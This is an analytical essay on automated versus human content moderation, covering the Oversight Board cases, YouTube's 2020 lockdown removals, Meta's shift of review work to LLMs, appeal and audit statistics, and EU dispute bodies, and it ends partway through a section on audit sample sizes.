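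In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City. It showed people, including children, lying injured or lifeless, and the caption blamed the Israeli army. Meta's software removed the video, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier had rated the video as very likely to break the rules.

According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, people at Meta examined the video only after the Board took up the case. They could not tell whether it showed internal organs, which the rule prohibited. They concluded that even if it did, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. Meta restored it with a warning screen, hid it from users under 18 and excluded it from recommendations to adults.

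The Board found that the removal had violated Meta's policies and its human rights responsibilities. It blamed insufficient human oversight, which the lowered thresholds might have made worse. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not that it can justify a preference for removing graphic posts that document or condemn possible war crimes. It considered the warning screen proportionate but the ban on recommendations disproportionate.

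Human review helps only if the rules let reviewers act on context. A reviewer might also have removed the video, because Meta told its reviewers to follow the letter of its prohibitions, and the relevant one gave them no option to add a warning screen instead. Anyone who thought they saw organs would have had to remove the post.

The other case began about a week after the attacks, when a Facebook user posted a video of a woman pleading for her life as kidnappers drove her away on a motorbike. The caption urged people to watch it to understand what Israel had suffered. Meta's software matched the video to a stored copy and removed the post. At the time, Meta's rules banned footage showing visible victims at the moment of a terrorist attack, whatever the reason for sharing it.

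The software had applied the rule correctly, but the reasons for the rule were changing. Families were now sharing such videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and the woman's own family had used this one. On about 20 October, Meta began to allow hostage videos behind a warning screen if people shared them to inform, condemn or call for a release. At first it allowed them only from accounts in its cross-check programme, because it was unsure that it had enough reviewers to cover everyone else. It extended the exception to all accounts on 16 November, for new posts only, and announced it on 5 December. Meta restored the original post, behind a warning screen and excluded from recommendations, after the Board selected the case.

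In *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, the Oversight Board concluded that the first removal was justified because it protected the hostages' dignity at a time when Hamas was spreading such videos and people feared broadcasts of executions. The Board also found the later exception justified, but said Meta had been too slow to extend it and to tell users about it. It accepted introducing the exception in stages but objected to using cross-check to do so, because Meta had described that programme as a way to prevent mistakes and was now using it to give some users more permissive rules. As in the Al-Shifa case, the Board approved the warning screen and rejected the ban on recommendations.

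For almost four weeks, a shortage of reviewers helped determine who could share the videos. Matching software works at any volume, but it cannot distinguish a family's appeal from a kidnapper's propaganda when the footage is the same, so people must apply any exception that depends on why a video was posted. A platform that plans to lower its thresholds in a crisis should arrange extra reviewers in advance.

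### Options between leaving a post up and removing it

A temporary hold does the least damage to a harmless post if it starts before publication, because the platform can then release the post as new. Holding a post that is already live does as much damage as removing it for the same length of time. If a post is about an event in progress, even a hold before publication can make the post worthless.

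If every view matters equally, either leaving a post up or holding it until review will always do at least as well as reducing its reach. Suppose that 30% of a certain kind of post break a rule and that each post would get 10,000 views before review. Leaving them all up produces an average of 3,000 views of violations per post, while holding them all prevents an average of 7,000 views of harmless posts. Halving their reach produces 1,500 views of violations and prevents 3,500 views of harmless posts. Reducing reach makes sense when views differ in value, for instance if an author's own followers have the most to gain from a post and strangers who get it as a recommendation are most likely to be harmed. In that case, the software can keep a doubtful post out of recommendations but still show it to followers.

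Truong and colleagues recommend reducing the reach of doubtful posts while a reviewer assesses them. This is compatible with the Board's two decisions, because in those cases Meta kept its restriction in place after people had decided the videos were worth showing. The other drawback of reducing reach is secrecy. The Board notes that platforms often demote posts without explanation, and an author who never learns of a restriction can't contest it.

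A warning screen lets adults decide whether to look, though fewer of them will see the post. It suits footage that might upset viewers, but it doesn't help a woman whose fake nude is circulating, because she is harmed when people share and view the picture, even with a warning. The software also has to be able to apply the screen, and in the Al-Shifa case, Meta's systems did not appear to be set up to put one on graphic videos that condemned violence.

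The platform can also warn the author. After the "cowardly bot" case, the Board recommended telling users when a single phrase was the problem, so that they could repost without it. Meta built a prompt that appears when software is confident that a post may break a rule. The Board reports that more than 100 million pieces of content triggered the prompt over 12 weeks in 2023, 17 million of them under the bullying policy. Meta's *Notifying Users Before Posting Potential Violations* (2025) reports that users deleted the post more than 20% of the time, and more than 25% of the time for bullying.

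After seeing a prompt, users withdrew over 20 million of 100 million posts without a reviewer's involvement, though most users posted anyway. Judging all 100 million by hand would have occupied about 3,000 reviewers at 400 posts a day each. But Meta's figures don't show how many of the withdrawn posts broke a rule, so some users may have censored harmless remarks. Prompts help people who got carried away, but they don't stop scammers and abusers, who learn from them which wording to avoid.

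Finally, software can act at once, as long as a person is guaranteed to check its decision within a set time. The time limit should depend on how fast posts age on the platform. An hour is long for a tweet, while a day makes little difference to most YouTube videos. Short limits are expensive because the platform must staff for its busiest hour. The invented platform with 139,500 flags a day needs about 115 reviewers on duty if the flags arrive evenly. If the busiest hour brings twice the average and every case must be settled within the hour, it needs about 230, many of whom will have little to do at other times.

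The platform must also decide in advance what happens when reviewers miss the time limit. A suspected child abuse image should stay hidden, but war footage should go back up behind a warning screen, because backlogs are most likely during a crisis, when people most need to see what is happening.

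## What happened when platforms gave software the larger share?

In March 2020, as countries locked down, YouTube sent home many of the roughly 10,000 people who checked videos for it. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the choice the company then faced. It could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations up. Or it could let software remove videos that nobody had checked and accept more wrong removals. YouTube chose the second option.

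### YouTube in lockdown

Normally, YouTube's software passed suspicious videos to reviewers, who cleared millions of them every quarter. In the spring of 2020, YouTube removed many videos without that check. Tubefilter (2020) reported the number of removals, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported the appeals. Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) gives the figures for late 2019, before the pandemic.

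| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos restored | Appeals that succeeded | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 23,000 | 22% | 0.4% |
| January to March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | about 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| April to June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% | 1.4% |

YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled, but these totals show a rise of 87%. Removals more than tripled for videos the software flagged as possible violent extremism or child endangerment, because the company had deliberately accepted lower accuracy in those categories. The child safety removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

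Users appealed just under 3% of removals, about the same share as in the previous quarter, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. This is good evidence that removals had become less accurate, though it doesn't show by how much. The 161,000 videos restored on appeal are a minimum count of mistaken removals, since most users never appeal. Applying the appeals' 50% success rate to all removals would give 5.7 million mistakes, but users who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The true number was probably well above 161,000, because reviewers clear many flagged videos in an ordinary quarter.

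The two-threshold rule helps explain what YouTube did. When no reviewer is available, software should remove a post if the probability that it breaks a rule is above W/(W + M), where W is the harm from a wrong removal and M is the harm from a missed violation. If W is 2 and M is 4 for an ordinary violation, the cut-off is one-third. If M is 40, as it might be for extremist videos, the cut-off falls to about 0.05, and most videos that score just above it are harmless. YouTube also reduced the harm from wrong removals. It didn't issue strikes, which count towards losing a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke a rule. If this halved W, the cut-off for ordinary violations would fall from one-third to one-fifth.

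By September 2020, YouTube was bringing human reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that a significant proportion of the removed videos had broken no rules, according to an extract in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). He said the company relied on people for more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

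YouTube lost reviewers and lowered its standard of accuracy at the same time, so the episode is not a clean comparison of software and people. If YouTube had kept its old thresholds, it would have made fewer wrong removals and missed more violations. The classifiers of 2020 were also much worse at reading context than LLMs are now.

### Meta asks its software for more confidence

In January 2025, Meta announced limits on its automated moderation. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said its filters were taking down a lot of content they shouldn't, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Meta would focus the filters on illegal content and severe violations, and would require much higher confidence before they removed anything. For milder violations, it would wait for a user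 to complain before acting.

Meta has since published several figures on its mistakes, beginning with *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025):

| Period | Meta's figure | Where |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals may have been mistakes | All platforms |
| First quarter of 2025 | Number of mistakes down by about half | United States |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Number of mistakes down by more than 75% since the effort began | United States |
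| Third quarter of 2025 | Just under 10% of removals wrong on Facebook, just under 13% on Instagram | Worldwide |
| End of June 2026 | About 9% of removals wrong on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | Worldwide |

The American figures are numbers of mistakes, while the others are the share of removals that were wrong. A platform can reduce the number of mistakes by removing less. Suppose that 10% to 20% of American removals were wrong in December 2024 and 10% were wrong by the middle of 2025. Meta would have had to remove 50% to 75% less for the number of mistakes to fall by 75%. This calculation is rough because it applies worldwide error rates to one country, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from removing less and a smaller part from better judgement.

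Removing less content can leave more harmful material on a platform. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025. Violent content rose again in the second quarter, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed to the company's changes to reduce mistakes. Meta then tightened its enforcement guidance. Its software also detected 12% less bullying and harassment, according to Social Media Today, partly because Meta had scaled back detection where it produced many wrong flags.

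More than a year later, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026). But Meta had announced looser hate speech rules along with the limits on its software, so the thresholds alone can't explain the rise. Some of the comments may no longer break any rule.

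### How many posts is "less than 0.1%"?

Meta reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. That is a share of everything posted, most of which nobody would consider removing. Of the posts Meta did remove, about one in ten was removed by mistake.

The number of wrong removals is large on either measure. If people posted 200 billion items in the quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million. Meta's own estimate was lower, at more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram (Nightingale, *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*), or about 570,000 a day in total.

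These counts also give a better estimate of how many people would be needed to check every removal. If 36.5 million mistakes were just under 10% of Facebook's removals, and 16.2 million were just under 13% of Instagram's, Meta removed at least 490 million items in the quarter, or 5.3 million a day. About 13,000 reviewers could check them all if each made 400 judgements a day. Facebook had around 15,000 reviewers in 2023, which would have been enough, but Meta has since decided to reduce that workforce.

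An average error rate can hide much higher error rates for particular rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the company estimates precision separately for each kind of violation, multiplies it by the number of removals of that kind, and adds up the results. If a platform removes 100 million items as spam with 95% precision and 1 million as threats with 70% precision, it makes 5.3 million mistakes. Its overall precision is almost 95%, but three in ten of the items it removed as threats were removed by mistake.

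The estimates also depend on who decides what counts as a mistake. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people sometimes label the same sampled post, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta acknowledges that these reviewers also make errors. The measure covers most, but not yet all, of the company's enforcement.

### LLMs take over the review queue

Meta's more cautious approach to removals did not mean more work for reviewers. In early 2025 it was already using LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when the company was sure they broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). On the invented platform with 139,500 flags a day, an LLM that correctly cleared half of the 49,500 harmless posts would reduce reviewers' work by 18%. Its mistakes would be missed violations, which are harder to notice than wrong removals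 because the person who posted has no reason to appeal.

Later that year, Meta reported that LLMs were doing better than people in some policy areas, and that in one test they had beaten both its existing software and its reviewers at spotting fake celebrity accounts. In March 2026 it announced a general plan. Meta (2026) said that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems once they "consistently perform better than our current methods". It would also rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its reviewers, such as Accenture. The announcement gave these early results:

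| Task | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Stopping scammers who trick people into giving away login details | 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Finding accounts that impersonate celebrities | User reports about the most impersonated celebrities down by over 80% |
| Finding adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations as review teams found, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower |
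| Finding scam ads and other serious violations in ads | Views of such ads down by 7% |

The result on solicitation is the most informative because it compares AI with reviewers on both missed violations and wrong flags. Suppose that review teams flagged 100 posts, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. An AI system that found twice as many violations with a 60% lower error rate would correctly flag 160 posts and wrongly flag about 14. If the result holds in ordinary use, keeping people on that task would leave more violations up and take down more harmless posts.

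All four tasks involve deception or solicitation, where software can use signals that a reviewer may miss. In another of Meta's examples, AI recognised a stolen account from a login in a new place, a password change and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless alone. The announcement gave no comparable results for hate speech, bullying or war footage, where the decision often depends on who is speaking and why. Meta said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but that describes coverage, not accuracy.

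Under Meta's plan, people would still make the most complex and consequential decisions, including those about reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts. Experts would also design, train and evaluate the AI systems. Meta wanted AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare some reviewers the most distressing material. It also wanted AI to handle areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods.

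The standard is sensible, but the announcement does not define "consistently" or specify whether the AI has to do better in every language and on every rule. Infobae (2026) reports that Meta's Transparency Center sets a stricter condition, under which AI takes the lead only if it outperforms current methods in all tests. The baseline can also fall. If a company cuts its review teams and the remaining staff have to hurry, they may become less accurate, and software can then pass the test without having improved.

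By June 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on the change, Meta was sending LLMs roughly half of the requests that would have gone to human reviewers, and it planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% to 2025, while heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) gives it as the current figure. If The Decoder's date is right, Meta had handed over half of these requests before it announced the condition for doing so. In either case, the percentage covers only work that used to reach a reviewer, and software was already making most removals without one.

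Sources told the *Financial Times* that the change would save Meta billions of dollars and help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denied that this was its motive and said it aimed to improve quality. Some employees said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the company lacked adequate measures of how well they worked, which Meta also disputed.

According to the same reports, Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Test results apply only to the model tested, so a company that changes models needs to repeat its tests. Meta trained the LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, which are good examples of hard cases but can also teach the models the reviewers' errors.

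### Meta's figures and its employees' accounts

In November 2026, several Meta employees anonymously told the *Guardian* that the change had gone badly. According to Harrison Dupré's (2026) summary of their accounts, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they described "skeleton teams" and said the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. One tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected, even if they knew somebody at the company. Infobae reports that the employees also said each fault reaches more users because AI works so much faster than a person.

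Press summaries differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams were left with two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae reports half or a third.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Since Meta has not published the reviewers' error rate, the first figure can't be turned into a number of mistakes:

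| If reviewers are wrong in | AI is wrong in | Fewer mistakes per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of decisions | 4.4% | 6,500 |
| 10% of decisions | 8.7% | 13,000 |
| 25% of decisions | 21.8% | 32,500 |

The improvement holds under all of these assumptions, but it is modest. It could also disappear if the company used the AI more widely, as companies tend to do when each decision takes less work. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision makes more mistakes in total once it makes about 15% more decisions.

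Meta's average is also compatible with much of what its employees described. Suppose reviewers are equally accurate in every language, and AI makes 25% fewer mistakes than they do in the languages that account for 90% of decisions. Even if AI made 95% more mistakes in the remaining languages, it would still make 13% fewer overall. An employee who handled complaints in one of those remaining languages would see the number of mistakes almost double. Meta could settle the question by publishing its results by language and by rule.

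Meta's regular reports give some support to the company's position. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from just under 13% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 8% at the end of June 2026, while LLMs were taking over much of the review work. Facebook's share hardly changed. If the new systems had made moderation much worse everywhere, these percentages should have risen. But the figures end five months before the employees spoke to the *Guardian*, and they can't show what happened to small groups of users.

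Meta also credits LLMs with reducing adult nudity on Facebook. The estimated share of views that go to such posts, known as prevalence, fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. This is the best public sign that LLMs have reduced missed violations across a whole platform. But in March 2026, Meta said it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well, and its next reports would reflect this. Changes in how people label samples had already moved its figures in 2025 without any change in what users saw, so some of the apparent fall in nudity could come from the new way of measuring it.

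### What a count of restricted accounts can show

Much of the press coverage in November cited Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship, mainly of groups concerned with reproductive health, gender and sexuality. Some outlets reported that it had recorded 657 cases on Meta's platforms in the first six months of 2026. Infobae, citing Tech Times' description of the group's report, gives 657 as the total for all platforms, in 44 countries, with 514 of them on Meta. Infobae's version is more likely to be right, because it gives a breakdown and the other version could be explained by someone mistaking the total for Meta's share.

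The group's own statement, published in Alexandra Geese's *How Meta/Instagram is silencing progressive voices* (2026), refers to more than 500 cases of "platform censorship" across Europe in 2026. It does not limit them to Meta, so it isn't enough to confirm either number.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations accounts* reports that the group counted 210 account removals and severe restrictions for 2025, up from 81 the year before. If the 210 and the 514 cover the same kinds of case on Meta's platforms, the monthly average rose almost fivefold, from about 18 to 86. Mistakenly using 657 instead of 514 would make the increase more than sixfold.

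A rise in recorded cases could mean that Meta restricted more accounts, or that more people had heard of the group and knew where to complain. The count may also include accounts that broke a rule and accounts that a human reviewer, rather than AI, restricted. The rate of such cases is unknown because no one knows how many similar accounts had no trouble.

Five hundred cases are few compared with the 570,000 wrong removals a day that Meta's figures imply for late 2025, but a list of named organisations can reveal losses that barely change an average across all posts, such as the removal of an abortion provider's account. A wave of removals and restrictions that began in October 2025, for example, affected more than 50 organisations within weeks. Meta denied that censorship was increasing. Outsiders can investigate what the accounts in a cluster like this had in common and check whether Meta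 restored them. Repro Uncensored knew of an appeal in 296 cases. It had a record of a reply in 98 of them and could not tell whether a person had written it.

### TikTok and YouTube since then

In the EU, TikTok's software now makes nearly all of the company's removals on its own, while YouTube still describes human review as the normal route for flagged videos. On disinfocode.eu, where platforms report what they do about disinformation, YouTube says machine learning is well suited to finding content similar to what the company has already removed. YouTube's Intelligence Desk team watches the news, social media and users' reports for new trends that the software has not learned to recognise.

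The three companies have different conditions for letting software act by itself:

| Platform | When software decides without a person | What people still decide | Published measure of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | When confidence is high and the violation is clear-cut | Doubtful cases and appeals | 97.6% of automated decisions in the EU correct, second half of 2025 |
| YouTube | When confidence is high | Most flagged videos, and appeals | Number of videos restored on appeal |
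| Meta, for its new AI systems | Where AI has consistently done better than existing methods | The most complex and consequential cases | 91% of removals correct on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, June 2026 |

TikTok and YouTube apply their conditions to each video, while Meta applies its condition to a whole system before deploying it. When a platform relies on confidence scores, the automated share can grow without anyone deciding to increase it, because a new model may give higher scores than the old one. Under Meta's approach, a system that passed its test on average may still decide individual posts that it interprets poorly. A platform could require both kinds of condition, testing the system for each rule and language and still sending doubtful posts to a person.

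The published measures of mistakes can't be used to rank the three platforms. TikTok's figure of 97.6% implies that 2.4% of its automated decisions in the EU were wrong. Worldwide, it restored 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, or 4.8% of the 184 million it removed that quarter. The two percentages don't contradict each other, because they cover different regions and the second includes removals by reviewers, but they do suggest caution about applying the 97.6% to TikTok as a whole.

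A high number of restored videos can also mean that a platform corrects its mistakes well. Google's *Transparency Report* says that each YouTube appeal goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision. If YouTube made appeals harder to file, it would restore fewer videos and its record would look better, but more wrong removals would stand.

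## Should people handle appeals or audit the system?

Once the software has acted, a platform can have its reviewers recheck every decision that a user contests. Or it can have experts judge a sample of decisions and fix the causes of any mistakes, such as a badly trained classifier or a wrong entry in a matching list.

We can compare appeals and audits on the invented platform with 10 million posts a day, which wrongly removes 49,500 of them. If one in ten users whose posts are removed appeals, with or without a good case, a team of 35 reviewers who made no mistakes would restore 4,950 harmless posts a day. An audit of 2,000 removals, at ten minutes each, would take one reviewer about 42 days. If it led to a repair that eliminated a tenth of the wrong flags, it would also prevent 4,950 wrong removals a day, and the users affected would not have to notice a removal, appeal and wait. But an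 audit can find a fault that nobody knows how to fix, and even this repair would leave 44,550 wrong removals a day.

### The case for auditing

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman set out the argument for audits in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They start with six purposes a human might serve in an automated system: correcting mistakes, giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected, assigning responsibility, helping users deal with the system, and preserving jobs.

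They consider half of these purposes weak reasons for human review in content moderation. The work is too unpleasant and badly paid to be worth preserving for its own sake, and EU law already deals with platforms' liability. They also doubt that having an overworked stranger on the other side of the world glance at a post serves anyone's dignity. The remaining purposes are correcting mistakes, giving reasons and helping users. A hurried review does little for any of them, partly because of automation bias.

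Griffin and Stallman make four proposals. Policy experts should judge representative samples of decisions and give detailed feedback. They think a small, well-trained and better-paid workforce would do this better than a large number of clickworkers. The software should show these experts what triggered a flag and learn from their corrections. If it confused news about terrorism with recruitment propaganda, for example, a reviewer could point out how they differ. The amount of review should depend on what the user stands to lose, so that someone banned from a platform can talk to a person, with narrow exceptions such as spam. And experts should shift their attention to whatever is most dangerous at the time, such as political misinformation before a close election.

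They also quote Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who argues for overseeing moderation systems instead of ruling on single posts. She thinks appeals alone would overload any workforce of a practical size.

Recent EU figures only partly support her. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. About 620 reviewers could look at them all at 400 judgements a day, but spending ten minutes on each would take about 5,100. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints would need 210 reviewers for a quick look or 1,750 for a careful one, nearly half the reviewers it had for the EU in early 2026. Platforms therefore have enough reviewers to look briefly at every appeal, but reviewing each one carefully would take up much of the time they have for other work.

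### Why an audit cannot replace a remedy

The main objection to the systemic view is that a platform owes a remedy to anyone it wrongly silences, however low its average error rate. If 65% of removals were correct, an audit of 2,000 would find 700 wrong ones, which the platform could restore. Other posts that the software removed for the same bad reasons would stay down unless the platform searched for similar cases.

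An appeal also lets the user supply information that the post lacks. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta began to let people say in an appeal that they had posted hateful language to condemn it, joke about it or raise awareness. In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals under its hate speech rules, and eight in ten of the users who appealed gave a reason of this kind. One in three of them said the post was a joke, and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. Some were no doubt lying, but a reviewer who knows the user's explanation can check whether the post supports it.

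An appeals process may need to let users do more than tick a box. According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission's preliminary view is that Meta's appeals process makes it difficult for EU users to explain why they disagree with a decision and provide evidence. Meta denies any breach and says it has changed the process since the Digital Services Act came into force.

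### What appeal figures leave out

Appeals are a poor way to count mistakes because most people never file one. On YouTube in the spring of 2020, users contested just under 3% of removals. Those who didn't appeal may have agreed with the decision, not understood it, or thought an appeal wasn't worth the trouble.

Missed violations are even harder to see, because the author has no reason to appeal and the people a post attacks may not know it exists. A reported post may not get reviewed either. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes how a user reported an AI-generated nude of an Indian public figure to Meta. The company's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then automatically closed the user's appeal. The case would not have appeared in any count of reversed decisions if the user had not then gone to the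 Oversight Board.

The figures that platforms do publish depend heavily on the denominator. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the EU complaints it decided in the second half of 2025, or about 7.1 million. The same number of reversals looks very different beside TikTok's other totals for that half-year, including the 112 million removals reported in Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*:

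| Reversals as a share of | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints decided | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Items removed | 112 million | 6.4% |
| All actions on TikTok's own initiative | 258.7 million | 2.8% |

All three percentages depend on who complains, so none of them is TikTok's error rate. TikTok also states that 97.6% of its automated decisions were accurate. If that applies to the 93.8% of removals that software made alone, about 2.5 million of those removals were wrong, far fewer than the 7.1 million reversals. Both figures may be correct, because complaints can also concern suspended accounts, reduced reach and posts that TikTok refused to remove. But then the accuracy figure leaves out many of the decisions that users contest successfully.

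Reversal rates are also hard to compare across platforms. Maynard found that YouTube reversed 9.6% of complaints, while the shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5%. YouTube's decisions may be more accurate, its appeals may be stricter, or more of its users may file hopeless complaints. YouTube reported 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same six months. That fits the last explanation, but the suspensions could also discourage people with good cases from complaining.

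### Second opinions from outside the platform

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counts eleven certified bodies, all currently free to the user. The platform pays the fees whichever side wins, but does not have to follow the ruling. Few people use these bodies. The largest platforms reported 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints they decided themselves.

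These bodies often rule against the platforms, though the published rates vary widely. The table draws on Maynard, the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*, and *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin.

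| Who decided, and when | Decisions counted | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Several bodies, first half of 2025 | Closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 52% |
| All bodies, second half of 2025 | 7,770 decisions reported by platforms | 85.5% |
| User Rights, 2025 | All concluded cases | 84.4% |
| User Rights, 2025 | Cases with a substantive legal review | 72.1% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | All 10,285 decisions | 88% |
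| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 decisions where it saw the content | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, October 2025 to September 2026 | Nearly 5,000 decisions where it saw the content | 74% |

Most of the gap between 88% and 59% comes from default decisions. If a platform does not hand over the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may rule for the user without seeing it, which it did 7,378 times in the year to March 2026. Those rulings are evidence that platforms do not cooperate, but they don't show whether the platforms misjudged the posts.

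Even the 59% covers only disputes brought by people who knew about the service and cared enough to use it. It also averages different kinds of dispute. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed, 63% of decisions to leave a post up and 35% of account suspensions. Encouragingly, nearly 5,000 disputes were about posts left up. Organisations as well as individuals bring these disputes, so they cover some of the missed violations that ordinary appeals do not.

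A surge in complaints about scams explains only part of the later rise to 74%. The centre found that the post broke the rules in 86% of about 1,000 cases where a platform had left up a reported scam, but without those cases the rate would still be about 71%. Platforms may also have become less accurate, or users and organisations may have become better at choosing cases.

Winning an appeal does not guarantee that the platform will act on the decision. A representative of the centre said in Gazeta Prawna's *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc* that platforms carried out about half of its decisions on restoring or removing content in 2025. Eder and colleagues report that at User Rights, the content ended up as the body recommended in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Appeals Centre Europe also took 65 days on average to decide, which is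 soon enough to recover an account but far too late for a post about the news.

Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees reward dispute bodies for handling many cases instead of handling them well. They offer this as a reason for an empirical study, and the evidence so far is inconclusive. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* (November 2026) summarises an outside study for the Commission, which found the system operational but listed fees among five problem areas. The other four were which disputes qualify, how platforms share information, whether they tell users about the service, and whether they carry out the rulings.

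Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that decisions on individual disputes can together reveal recurring faults in moderation. He runs Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in the argument, but the scam cases support it. Of about 1,000 scam complaints, 86% were justified, so something is wrong with how platforms handle those reports. The complaints weren't a random sample, so they can't show how common the fault is, but they can show a platform where to audit first.

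### The Colombian police cartoon

A platform can receive hundreds of justified appeals and still not fix the fault behind them. This happened at Meta after a reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon to a bank of banned images from criminal organisations. The cartoon imitated the crest of Colombia's national police, with three officers beating a person on the ground. A Facebook user in Colombia posted it in a comment in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. Meta's software removed it in January 2022 because it matched the image in the bank.

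According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), users appealed 215 removals of identical copies of the cartoon, and reviewers granted 210 of the appeals. The user whose case reached the Board was among the five who lost. Meta rejected that appeal under a different rule, on violence and incitement, and later admitted that this was also wrong.

Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the image in the bank. The number of removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at around the time of the removal, but nobody had reviewed the image when the Board raised the case a month later. Meta only then took the image out of the bank, restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts.

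Meta would not let the Board publish the total number of removals. If users appealed about 3% of removals, as they did on YouTube in 2020, the 215 appeals would imply roughly 7,000 removals, most of them affecting people who never complained.

Requiring a second person to approve each entry might not have prevented this. Meta told the Board that two reviewers already had to agree before an image entered banks of this kind. The decision does not explain whether both reviewers made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. A platform therefore also needs a way to catch bad entries after they start causing removals.

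A platform could automatically recheck any banked image once ten appeals have been decided and at least five have succeeded. If the image was banked correctly and reviewers mistakenly grant 5% of appeals, the chance of a needless recheck is about 1 in 16,000. The cartoon would certainly have met this threshold, because only five of its appeals failed in all. The software should stop acting on an image as soon as it meets the threshold, and a named team should have a deadline for reviewing it, because in the Colombian case the alert worked but nobody acted on it.

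The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked content with many successful appeals, set time limits for removing bad entries, and publish error rates for the banks under each policy. Meta accepted the first recommendation in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement after a small number of successful appeals if the success rate is high enough. Some established banks already pulled out content with many appeals within 48 hours for possible review. Meta refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for one part of its system would mislead because later steps may correct an early mistake. The cartoon case is weak support for that argument, because the later steps corrected 210 copies but missed the bank entry that caused the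 errors.

### How large does an audit have to be?

A trigger based on appeals can't detect mistakes that nobody contests, so a platform also needs random samples. If auditors judge n removals and find a precision of p, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

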